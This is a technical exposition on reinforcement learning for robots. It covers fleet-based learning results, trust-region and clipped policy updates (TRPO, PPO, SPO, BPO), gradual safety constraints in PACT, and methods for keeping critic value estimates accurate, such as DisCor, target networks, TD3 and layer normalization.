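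### What robots gained from their own attempts

The table compares three of the 2026 results on real hardware. None of the systems used human takeovers during this stage.

| | Cable task (PARTS) | Eight tabletop tasks (FIND) | Phone packaging (96 robots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot time | 29 minutes | 6 hours in a typical run | 660 robot-hours |
| Success before | 50% | 55% | 79.2% |
| Success after | 95% | 71.9%, averaged over five runs | 98.3% |
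| Final test trials | 20 | 800 | 120 |
| Human work during learning | Resets the robot couldn't do itself | 30 rescues in 456 attempts | A label and a reset for each of 9,834 attempts |

FIND needed the least routine help, but a person had to rearrange the scene about every 12 minutes on average. In 21 of the 30 cases, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. The tasks also suited the method because they had a natural reverse, which many real jobs lack.

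The 96 robots collected their data in a single day. Faults interrupted 22 of them, but the others carried on, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its total robot time. The learner imitated only actions from successful attempts. For each failed attempt, it took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end, searched the successful attempts for similar moments, and trained on those moments more often.

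This search was essential. In a test with 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7%. Without the search, the learner drew evenly from its own successes and fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. Successful attempts mostly show situations the policy can already handle, so copying them evenly gives it little practice in those where it fails.

The results also depended on how often the robots received a new policy. They were best with a new policy every 500 training updates. Sending one every 100 updates lowered the success rate to 75.0%, possibly because each policy then collected too little data.

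The researchers also tried RECAP, the method behind $\pi^*_{0.6}$, on data from the fleet. It averaged about 86% over the five tasks, compared with 97.3% for their own method. But they ran only one round of RECAP, whereas Physical Intelligence ran more than one.

Smaller fleets did worse. With eight robots, the policies for phone packaging and stool assembly ended up performing worse than when they started. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet provided more data as well as more variety. The experiment doesn't show whether eight robots could have caught up by running for longer.

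## Limiting how far each update moves the policy

Every update relies on data gathered by the policy it is about to replace. The further the new policy moves from the old one, the less useful that data is for predicting how the new policy will perform. Many algorithms therefore use a trust region, which limits how far one update can move the policy from the one that gathered the data.

In the earlier pump example, a bad update moved the mean speed by four standard deviations, from $h+0.5$ to $h-1.5$. The KL divergence between those two policies is 8. Limiting the divergence to 0.02 per update would have allowed the mean to move by only 0.1. The learner would have needed 20 updates in the wrong direction to move as far, with a fresh batch of data before each one.

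### What old data can predict

Suppose a robot reaches for an object from the front or from the side, then grips it softly or firmly. The return is 10 from the front with either grip, 12 from the side with a soft grip, and 0 from the side with a firm grip. Under the old policy, the robot reaches from the side 1% of the time and always grips softly when it does, so the average return is 10.02.

An update now makes the robot always come from the side and always grip firmly. Under the old policy, coming from the side has an advantage of +1.98, and gripping firmly from the side has an advantage of −12. But the old policy came from the side only 1% of the time, so averaging over its data shrinks the grip's −12 to −0.12. The predicted gain is 1.98 − 0.12 = 1.86, but the return actually drops from 10.02 to 0.

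The gain from a small update in the same direction is far more predictable. If the robot comes from the side 2% of the time and grips firmly in 1% of those cases, the predicted gain is 0.0188 and the real gain is 0.0176.

The performance difference identity, which goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), explains the difference. It gives the new policy's return exactly:

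$$\eta(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected return, $\pi$ is the old policy, $\pi'$ is the new one, and $A_\pi$ is the advantage under the old policy. The weight $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected number of visits that the new policy makes to state $s$, with later visits discounted. Nobody knows these weights until the new policy has run. The usual estimate, called the surrogate, uses the old policy's visits instead:

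$$L_\pi(\pi') = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

The surrogate is inaccurate when an update changes both the visits and the actions. In the gripper example, its error is the increase in side approaches times the increase in firm grips times 12. Halving both changes roughly halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to a quarter, so a small enough update with a positive predicted gain does improve the policy.

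### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford worked out how small is small enough. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, first finds a policy $\pi'$ that usually chooses actions with a high advantage. It then mixes a little of that policy into the current one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s)$$

Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the average advantage of the actions $\pi'$ would choose in the states the current policy visits. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and returns are rescaled to the same range, a step of $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ raises the return by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$.

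With $\gamma=0.99$, $R=1$ and $\mathbb{A}=0.1$, the step is 0.00025, so the controller follows the new policy for one action in 4,000. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125. Since the return can't exceed 1, the algorithm can make at most 800 such updates before $\mathbb{A}$ has to fall. Switching to $\pi'$ completely would be much faster, but improvement would be guaranteed only if $\pi'$ chose better actions in every state.

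This approach is awkward with neural networks because the controller becomes a mixture of all the policies it has learned. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that versions using approximate value functions have so far lacked the guarantee of improvement at every step.

### From the bound to TRPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any policy that chooses actions at random, with no need for a mixture:

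$$\eta(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C\,\max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, $C$ is 39,600. If the surrogate predicts a gain of 1, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the divergence stays below about 0.000025 in every state. For a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, the mean must then move by less than 0.7% of that standard deviation.

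When no advantage exceeds 1, a change that small can produce a predicted gain of at most about 0.71. The bound can guarantee an improvement of at most about 0.13 for any single update, although the return could in principle rise by up to 100.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a later, less strict form of the bound. With a sharper conversion to KL divergence, this form reduces $C$ to 9,900 in the same example, but that still limits the divergence to about 0.0001 for a predicted gain of 1.

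Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that steps of the size their theory recommends would be very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), relaxes the theory in two ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$, and it applies that limit to the average divergence over the states in the data instead of the largest one:

$$\max_{\pi'}\; L_\pi(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\big]\le\delta$$

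*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proved that limiting the policy's average change across states still bounds how much worse an update can make it. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, however, this bound is lower than the worst possible loss only if the limit, $\delta$, is below about 0.00005. Limits used in practice are often hundreds of times larger, so the support for them comes from experiments.

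### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO has to solve a constrained problem at every update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with an objective that ordinary gradient steps can optimise. For each action in the data, PPO computes the ratio $r$ between its new and old probabilities and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(r A,\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)\Big]$$

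where $A$ is the estimated advantage and $c$ is the clip width, often 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action 10% of the time. If the advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising the probability to 12% but nothing beyond that. If it is negative, the objective rewards lowering the probability to 8% and no further. If the update moves an action the wrong way, for example by raising a bad action to 15%, the minimum keeps the full penalty and the gradient pushes the probability back down.

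Schulman and colleagues compared several limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the best result.

| Limit on each update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip width 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip width 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip width 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, target 0.01 | 0.74 |
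| Adaptive KL penalty, target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty, four strengths | 0.62 to 0.72 |

The score without a limit is negative because one task ended far below the random policy. Every limit scored much higher than no limit, and the differences between the limits were small by comparison. The adaptive penalty's strength doubles after an update whose divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, and halves after one whose divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5.

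### Why clipping doesn't bound the change

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to change the policy but not the change itself. Clipping is therefore neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee.

When PPO starts on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped, so the first gradient step can move a ratio well past the clipping limit. Beyond the limit, a sample's gradient is zero if its ratio has moved in the direction its advantage favours, so nothing pulls the ratio back. Other samples still change the network's shared parameters, which can push the ratio even further out.

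Clipping also applies only to the actions in the data, as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Suppose a pump has three settings with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the learner has tried only the first in some state. An update could leave the first at 50% while moving the second to nearly zero and the third to nearly 50%. The ratio for the sampled action would be 1, but the KL divergence would grow without limit as the second probability approached zero. Larger batches make such cases less likely.

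*Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares PPO with the paper's own method, SPO, on six simulated robot tasks, using policy networks with three and seven layers. It measures the ratio deviation, which is the average distance of the ratios from 1 in a batch. The table gives the highest deviation during training.

| | PPO, 3 layers | SPO, 3 layers | PPO, 7 layers | SPO, 7 layers |
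|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest deviation, range over tasks | 0.16–3,690 | 0.07–0.18 | 113–4,019 | 0.16–0.19 |
| Tasks with the higher return | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

With three layers, PPO's deviation stayed below 0.23 on four tasks, and PPO had the higher return on three of them. On the other two tasks, its deviation reached the thousands and SPO did better. Clipping thus seems to work better than a stricter limit unless the ratios move far outside the clipping range. The seven-layer comparison is somewhat unfair to PPO because Xie and colleagues didn't retune the settings for the deeper networks.

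Limiting the size of each update doesn't ensure good learning. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) found no strong link between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy. *Mirror Learning* (2022) observes that PPO often trains stably even though it fails to constrain the size of its updates.

### Stricter limits

SPO replaces clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation:

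$$\mathbb{E}\left[rA - \frac{|A|}{2c}(r-1)^2\right]$$

Each term is highest when the ratio is $1+c$ for a good action or $1-c$ for a bad one. With $c=0.2$ and an advantage of 1, the gradient at a ratio of 1.5 is −1.5, which pulls the ratio back towards 1.2, while PPO's gradient there is zero. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same penalty to a controller that plans by sampling possible actions.

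*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the best update when every ratio must stay between $1-c$ and $1+c$. In simple cases, this ideal update multiplies the probability of every action with above-median value by $1+c$ and that of every other action by $1-c$. It favours better actions in every state, so by the performance difference identity it can't lower the return, whichever states the new policy visits more often.

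A real network can only approximate the ideal update and uses estimated advantages. The guarantee for the trained policy is weaker because it subtracts terms for the approximation error, including the worst error in any state. Ao and colleagues' practical algorithm, BPO, trains the network to match the ideal ratios and pulls back any that overshoot.

On a simulated hopping robot, BPO reached a return of 3,505, compared with 2,498 for PPO. BPO also scored higher on a four-legged ant, with 4,871 to PPO's 4,230, but PPO was slightly ahead on a swimming robot. BPO was clearly better at training a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk on rough ground. However, SAC, which is off-policy, beat both of these on-policy algorithms on the ant and on a simpler humanoid task.

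Other methods focus on different kinds of change:

- *Directional-Clamp PPO* (2025) adds a penalty when a ratio moves far in the wrong direction, such as when a good action becomes much less likely.
- *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) limits updates by how much the old and new action distributions overlap, which makes the limit sensitive to extreme ratios.
- *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) puts an explicit limit on updates to diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing random noise.

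All three report good results on simulated control tasks, but these results don't show how the limits perform when a robot learns on real hardware.

### Safe but useless behaviour

A change in the training objective can also move a policy too far. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started with diffusion policies for two-armed robots that had learned their tasks from demonstrations, then trained them to avoid unsafe movements, such as poking an object with the gripper or tilting a bottle that isn't above the cup. This safety training penalized unsafe movements but didn't reward completing the task.

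A robot that never touches anything has no unsafe contacts, so a policy can meet this objective without doing anything useful. Three on-policy methods that the researchers tried seem to have ended up there:

- **AWR** copies the learner's own actions and gives much more weight to those with a high advantage.
- **RFT** copies only the attempts that pass a filter for success and safety.
- **QSM** changes the policy along the gradient of the action values, which here came from the safety costs.

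On two simulated tasks, the success rates of AWR and QSM were moderate at first, then quickly fell to almost zero. RFT also got much worse, especially at picking up two bottles. A KL penalty and slower updates, added to make training more stable, didn't prevent the collapse.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures of AWR and RFT to a feedback loop. The advantage estimates were noisy, so most of the weight went to a few attempts that didn't represent the whole task. Copying those attempts made the policy narrower, and it lost some of its skills. The next batch of data came from safe situations in which the robot made no progress. Since the objective contained no reward for the task, nothing in this data pushed the policy back towards useful behaviour.

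This explanation is plausible, but the plots show only success rates, so they don't test each step of it. It also fits RFT less well than AWR, because selecting successful attempts does provide information about the task until successes become very rare.

### Tightening constraints gradually

PACT, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, looks for a safer policy that stays close to the original policy $\mu$. For safety costs $c_k$ with weights $\lambda_k$, its ideal policy after round $i$ is

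$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto \mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\eta_i\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(s,a)\Big)$$

$\eta_i$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. A value of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, and a value of 1 applies the constraints at full strength. In each round, the robot collects new attempts with its current policy, and the learner uses them to train the policy towards a slightly safer target.

Small increases in $\eta$ limit how far the policy can move in each round. If the total weighted cost varies by at most $\Delta\ell$, the average KL divergence between successive ideal policies is at most $(\eta_i-\eta_{i-1})\,\Delta\ell$. When $\Delta\ell = 2$, imposing the full cost at once could produce a divergence of up to 2. With 20 equal increases, the limit is 0.1 per round, and the learner gets new data after each one. Because the network only approximates the ideal policy, the real change can be larger.

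The most direct evidence for gradual tightening is that PACT without it also got worse over time and eventually fell to almost zero success. Full PACT collapsed on most tasks too when the cost weights were five or ten times larger.

The table shows averages over four simulated tasks. A safe attempt is one that meets every safety requirement.

| Method | Successful attempts | Safe attempts |
|---|---|---|
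| Starting policy | 58% | 36% |
| PPO | 68% | 42% |
| DIPO | 69% | 44% |
| Online PLD | 72% | 49% |
| PACT | 86% | 71% |

DIPO improves sampled actions by following the gradient of the safety cost, and online PLD lets a safer teacher policy take over during each attempt. The success rate could rise even without a task reward because many unsafe movements, such as poking a bottle, also made the task fail.

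Across seven tasks, PACT improved all four starting policies. The weakest policy gained the least, going from a 27% success rate to 43%, probably because it lacked basic skills that safety training couldn't supply. On real robots, PACT raised the safe rate by 36.0% on average and task progress by 36.8% in four tasks with 25 trials each, including moving an egg and placing a heat sink on a graphics card.

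PACT needs to know the positions of objects during training to calculate how an action should change to become safer. PPO received only the costs, so its lower scores don't isolate the effect of gradual tightening. PACT also doesn't guarantee safety. Diffusion Policy, one of the policies PACT started from, succeeded 80% of the time at stacking blocks in simulation after training but was safe only 48% of the time.

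### Small steps and large improvements

Dasagi and colleagues object that a limit on policy changes prevents large improvements as well as large losses. They prefer to allow any update and undo the bad ones. This is attractive in a simulator, but on a real machine a bad policy has to run before anyone can detect that it is bad.

The limit applies to each update separately, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. With a KL limit of 0.02, a policy of fixed width can move its mean by 0.2 standard deviations per update, or by 10 standard deviations in 50 updates. Taking many small steps requires extra data, because the learner needs a new batch for each one. In Schulman and colleagues' PPO experiments, the narrowest clip width performed only slightly worse than the best one, while removing the limit led to very poor performance.

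A stricter limit can permit a higher learning rate. In Ao and colleagues' experiments with humanoid and four-legged robots, the software adjusted the learning rate to keep the KL divergence near a target. It often set higher rates for BPO than for PPO, which suggests that PPO's updates overshot the target more often.

The objection is stronger when the policy has to get worse before it can get better. A robot that shuffles may have to fall many times before it learns to run, and it won't learn to run through small updates that each have to improve the return. More varied starting states or demonstrations may help more than a looser limit.

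Very small steps can also make useful data rare, as with the best of the three pump settings earlier. When Kakade and Langford followed the exact gradient in infinitely small steps on a problem with two states, visits to a state where the policy still had to improve fell from 20% to as low as 0.00001%. They addressed this by starting some episodes in states the policy rarely reaches.

*PPO-BR* (2025) argues that a fixed clip width can also be too tight early in training and too loose later, when the policy is less random. A change in the mean action that is harmless for a very random policy can be drastic for a precise one. For example, moving the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but 0.5 if it is 0.1.

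### Choosing the step size, passes and batch size

For PPO on a new control task, a clip width of 0.2 and a KL target of about 0.01 are reasonable starting points. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 on their simulated robots, with 2,048 steps per batch and ten passes over each batch. Since clipping doesn't enforce its own limit, the training program should also check the divergence:

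1. After each pass, measure the average KL divergence between the current policy and the one that collected the batch.
2. If it exceeds about 1.5 times the target, stop and collect new data.
3. If this regularly happens after the first pass, lower the learning rate.
4. If the divergence stays far below the target and learning is slow, raise the learning rate a little.

The average divergence can be small even when the policy changes a lot in rare states. If 1% of states have a divergence of 2 and the rest don't change, the average is 0.02. Those states may be the ones near a safety limit, so the largest divergence and the largest ratio are worth recording too.

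More passes over each batch get more learning out of it but also move the policy further from the one that collected the data. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* found that PPO consistently broke its ratio limit with ten passes but stayed within it with one. On a real robot, a few passes, with a check after each on how far the policy has moved, are a sensible compromise, because a single pass uses expensive data only once.

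Wu and colleagues found that extra passes can harm other methods too. On a task where the robot hands over an apple, PACT's success rate after five rounds was 75% with 288 attempts per round and 100 passes. Doubling the passes lowered it to 45%, below the starting policy's 63%, and halving the attempts instead lowered it to 47%. The other three tasks were much less sensitive to the number of passes.

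Batch size matters because, as in Kumar and colleagues' auction, limiting the length of a step doesn't correct its direction. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (Corrado and Hanna, 2026) gives an example of a wrong direction. A policy chooses equally often between two actions worth 20 and 15. If a batch of ten happens to contain the better action four times and the worse one six times, the better action totals 80 and the worse one 90, so the update makes the better action less likely.

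This happens 38% of the time with ten samples, about 7% of the time with 100, and almost never with 1,000. Subtracting a baseline of 17.5, the average value, also solves the problem here, but real advantage estimates are noisy, so larger batches still help. At 20 decisions per second, a robot can collect a batch of 2,048 steps in less than two minutes, not counting resets.

When collecting more data is impractical, Corrado and Hanna's method samples actions that appear too rarely in the batch. This brings the data closer to what the current policy would produce on average, and it made learning more data-efficient on simulated robots. On a real machine, these actions need the same safety limits as any others.

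## Keeping value estimates accurate enough to learn from

Limiting the size of an update doesn't help much if the critic points it in the wrong direction. A critic trains partly on its own earlier estimates, so its errors can spread and grow. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic overrates, and those actions make up more of the next batch of data.

### Training on its own estimates

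In the water-tank example, the critic trained towards a target that came mostly from its own estimate of what follows. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

Instead of bootstrapping, a learner can wait until the episode ends and train on the measured return, which is right on average but varies a lot between episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice as a trade of variance for bias. Bootstrapped targets vary less, but any error in the critic carries over to the policy's updates.

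Small errors can add up. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, write $\delta_t$ for the error that training leaves at step $t$ and show that the critic then learns

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}(r_i-\delta_i)\Big]$$

A learned value estimate equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of all later errors. With $\gamma=0.99$, a steady error of 0.1 per step shifts the estimate by up to 10. Errors in both directions would partly cancel, but choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates.

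### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose two pump settings both have a true value of 10. The critic independently estimates each as 9 or 11 with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average. The higher estimate is 9 only when both are 9, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 11, so on average it is 10.5.

DQN's training target uses the highest estimated action value in the next state, which tends to be too high when the estimates contain errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the average overestimate for $m$ actions with the same true value, when the errors in their estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. It is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, or 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

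Bootstrapping passes the bias on to earlier states. If every state has ten such actions and every round of updates adds fresh errors of the same kind, the values end up about 81 too high with $\gamma=0.99$, although no single error exceeds 1.

In practice, the controller overestimates the value of some actions more than others, which can change how the actions rank. Overestimating every action by the same amount would be harmless because the ranking would stay the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated its returns on several Atari games. In two games where the overestimates were extreme, the scores fell when the overestimation began.

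A robot's learner can't compare every possible joint speed, so it usually adjusts the policy's action in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this also causes overestimates under some basic assumptions, and measured them in DDPG on simulated hopping and walking robots. They describe a feedback loop in which an inaccurate critic gives a poor action a high value estimate, and the next policy update makes that action more likely.

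### When trying an overrated action corrects the critic

This loop can also correct itself. Suppose the critic values full voltage at 12 when it is worth 5, and each episode lasts one action. The policy chooses full voltage, the learner observes a reward of 5, and the critic's estimate falls. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback. It works only for overrated actions, since a policy rarely tries those the critic underrates.

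In longer tasks, the target for an action depends on the critic's estimates for later states. If those estimates are wrong, repeating the action produces the same wrong target.

Kumar, Gupta and Levine illustrate this with a tree of seven states, where the learner goes left or right at each level and gets a reward only at the bottom. Every episode passes through the top state but reaches only one of the four bottom states, so the data that could correct the critic is the rarest. The critic uses the same parameters for several states, so frequent updates near the top, based on wrong targets, can undo correct values at the bottom. Updating the states from the bottom up gives the right values within a few rounds.

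For larger problems of this kind, with $2^H$ states, a learner using its own data can provably need a number of updates that grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is only 2.7 for $H=100$, but about 23,000 for $H=1{,}000$. The result therefore matters mainly for tasks much longer than the period over which discounted rewards still carry much weight.

Their experiments on much smaller problems, where the true values were known, gave the learner every possible step, so poor exploration couldn't explain any failure. The critic's error still rose or fluctuated for long periods. With data from the current policy only, the critic could settle on wrong values. A replay buffer made this less common, but returns sometimes fell even after coming close to the best possible.

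### Giving less weight to unreliable targets

The DisCor method keeps the learner's data but changes how much each sample counts. It trains a second network, $\Delta$, to estimate how much error has accumulated in each of the critic's values. Each sample then gets the weight

$$w(s,a)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=5$, a sample whose next value has an estimated error of 10 counts about one-sixth as much as one with an error of 1. Training therefore concentrates on samples with reliable targets, roughly as if it worked upwards from the bottom of the tree.

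Prioritised experience replay, an older method, does almost the opposite. It favours samples where the critic's estimate is furthest from the target, even if the target itself is wrong. It performed poorly on the robot tasks in the DisCor study.

Kumar, Gupta and Levine added their weights to SAC and DQN:

- On six simulated manipulation tasks, such as hammering and inserting a peg, the success rate was about 50% higher than SAC's on average, according to the researchers' own summary in Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020).
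- When one policy had to learn ten manipulation tasks, its success rate was 1.5 times SAC's. After 500,000 steps it had made progress on seven tasks, compared with three for SAC.
- On standard simulated robots, which SAC already controls well, the gain was small but consistent.
- On three Atari games, DisCor usually learned faster than DQN and scored higher.

These results make reweighting worth trying on difficult tasks. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody knows the true values in the robot tasks. The error network also learns by bootstrapping, so its estimates can be wrong. On the small problems, a version that used the true errors did somewhat better than DisCor.

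### Two learners, one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance a learner loses when it trains on another learner's data instead of its own. They trained pairs of learners on 57 Atari games with Double DQN. In each pair, only the active learner played the game, but both learners trained on the same batches of its data in the same order. The two networks differed only in their random starting parameters.

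The passive learner generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two learners rated different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive learner greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

Another experiment removed the difference in starting parameters. The researchers copied a trained learner, froze the original and used it to generate data for the copy. The copy started with the same good policy that generated its data, yet its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. When they froze the replay buffer instead, performance fell more slowly but in much the same way. This is a good reason not to let updates continue while a robot is out of service.

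The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive learner's training data came from its own actions, and it disappeared when half did.

Bootstrapping made the problem worse but did not cause it. When the passive learner used the active learner's targets, it no longer overestimated values, but it still learned well only in the easiest games. The copy of a trained learner collapsed even when it trained on measured returns.

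Ostrovski and colleagues blame the network's value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. A good player seldom makes bad moves, so its games contain little evidence of how bad those moves are. The passive critic can therefore keep overrating them, as can any critic that trains only on stored data. The gap narrowed when the active learner took more random actions, which fits this explanation. Iordan and colleagues saw the same effect on their simplified Breakout, where a learner trained on another agent's preferred actions performed poorly but did far better when 30% of the recorded actions were random.

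The DisCor study's findings about self-generated data and those of the tandem experiments can both hold, because the two make different comparisons. The tandem experiments compare learners that have some of their own data with learners that have none, while DisCor compares two ways of weighting that data. A learner can need its own data to correct the values of actions it overrates and still be slow to correct errors that start in states it rarely visits.

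*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) extends the tandem test to learners that train with a learned model of the system. Again, a passive learner trained on an active learner's data could not correct its own errors the way the active learner did. Data from deliberate exploration partly made up for this, which matters for robots that have to learn from data they didn't collect.

### Target networks: slowing the feedback

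A critic's target depends on its own estimates, so updating the critic also changes the target. Suppose a critic has a single parameter $w$ and values one state at $w$ and the next at $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct $w$ is 0. If $w$ starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the data contains only the first state, the target is $0.99\times 2=1.98$. Each update raises $w$, which raises the target, and the values grow without limit.

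If the learner also visits the second state, it trains on a target of 0 there, because the episode ends with no reward. With equal numbers of samples from both states, the downward pull on $w$ is about four times as strong as the upward pull, so the error disappears.

A target network is a delayed copy of the critic, used to compute the targets. DQN replaces the copy with the current critic at regular intervals. DDPG instead moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current critic at each update. If the critic stopped changing, a fraction of 0.005 would halve the distance between them in about 138 updates.

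In the example without the second state, a target network holds the target at 1.98 until the next copy, then at 3.92, then at 7.76. The target grows more slowly but doesn't stop growing. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) says more generally that target networks make the updates steadier but don't change where they end up.

Slowing the feedback still helps a great deal in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on a simulated hopping robot with fast and slow target networks. With a fixed policy, all the critics reached similar values, but when the policy also learned from the critic, the values diverged with fast targets. The researchers therefore also update the policy only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce its errors.

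Because of the delay, the targets are always somewhat out of date. In experiments from *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), very frequent copying sometimes failed completely. Copying at moderate intervals led to fast learning that soon levelled off, while copying at long intervals was slow but successful. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce the problem of outdated targets by favouring samples on which the current critic and its delayed copy agree.

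### Paired critics: checking the highest estimate

A second critic addresses the bias from choosing the highest estimate. In the example with two pump settings, one critic can choose the setting and an independent critic can estimate its value. The second critic's errors are unrelated to the choice, so its estimates average 10, the correct value.

Real critics are not independent, because they train on the same data. Double DQN uses the target network as its second critic, but Fujimoto and colleagues found that in actor-critic learners the two networks were too similar for this to help much. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower value in the target:

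$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_{\theta_i'}\big(s',\,\pi_{\phi'}(s')+\varepsilon\big)$$

Here $Q_{\theta_i'}$ and $\pi_{\phi'}$ are the delayed copies of the critics and the policy. The small random noise $\varepsilon$ prevents the policy from exploiting a narrow peak in the critic's values. In the pump example, the lower value averages 9.75, so this method replaces an overestimate of 0.5 with an underestimate of 0.25.

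The table shows average returns over ten runs with different parts of TD3 removed.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| One critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Two critics, without taking the lower value | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| No delay in policy updates | 9,590 | 2,407 | 4,695 | 3,754 |
| No noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

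The second critic made the largest difference on Ant and no worthwhile difference on HalfCheetah. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) also found that performance dropped substantially when overestimation was not controlled. Its method has the critic predict a range of possible returns and discards the highest predictions.

Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimating an action's value to overestimating it, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so these errors spread less. But the value of an avoided action never gets corrected. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, warn that taking the lower value estimate can be too conservative, especially when rewards are rare, and suggest testing this choice on each new task.

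### Layer normalization: limiting values for unseen actions

Two critics may both give values that are far too high to actions missing from the data. Ball and colleagues use layer normalization to limit these values in RLPD, the method that mixes stored and new data equally. Layer normalization rescales the signals inside the network so that their overall size stays within a fixed range.

A critic's last step multiplies its internal features $\psi(s,a)$ by a set of weights $w$. If normalization keeps the length of $\psi$ at or below 1, then

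$$|Q(s,a)|=\big|w^\top\text{relu}(\psi(s,a))\big|\le\|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\|\le\|w\|$$

The same limit applies to every action, even those the learner has never tried. Standard layer normalization allows longer feature vectors, which changes the limit by a constant factor. The critic can still be wrong about an unseen action, but it is unlikely to value that action far above those in the data. Unlike a pessimistic critic trained on stored data, layer normalization doesn't discourage the policy from trying new actions. In experiments, SAC could diverge on complex tasks when half of its training data was stored data, and layer normalization prevented this.

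Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, tested a stricter version that scales the final features to a length of exactly 1. They collected 1,000 random samples from a simulated finger that spins an object, then trained SAC on them for up to 100,000 updates without new data. The ordinary critic's value estimates diverged, even for actions in the data, and learning was slow to recover. With normalization, the values stayed realistic and the learner improved as soon as new data arrived.

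Keeping the policy close to recorded actions also reduced the divergence, which suggests that it starts when value estimates are too high for actions missing from the data. The researchers think the optimiser's momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, then makes the divergence worse.

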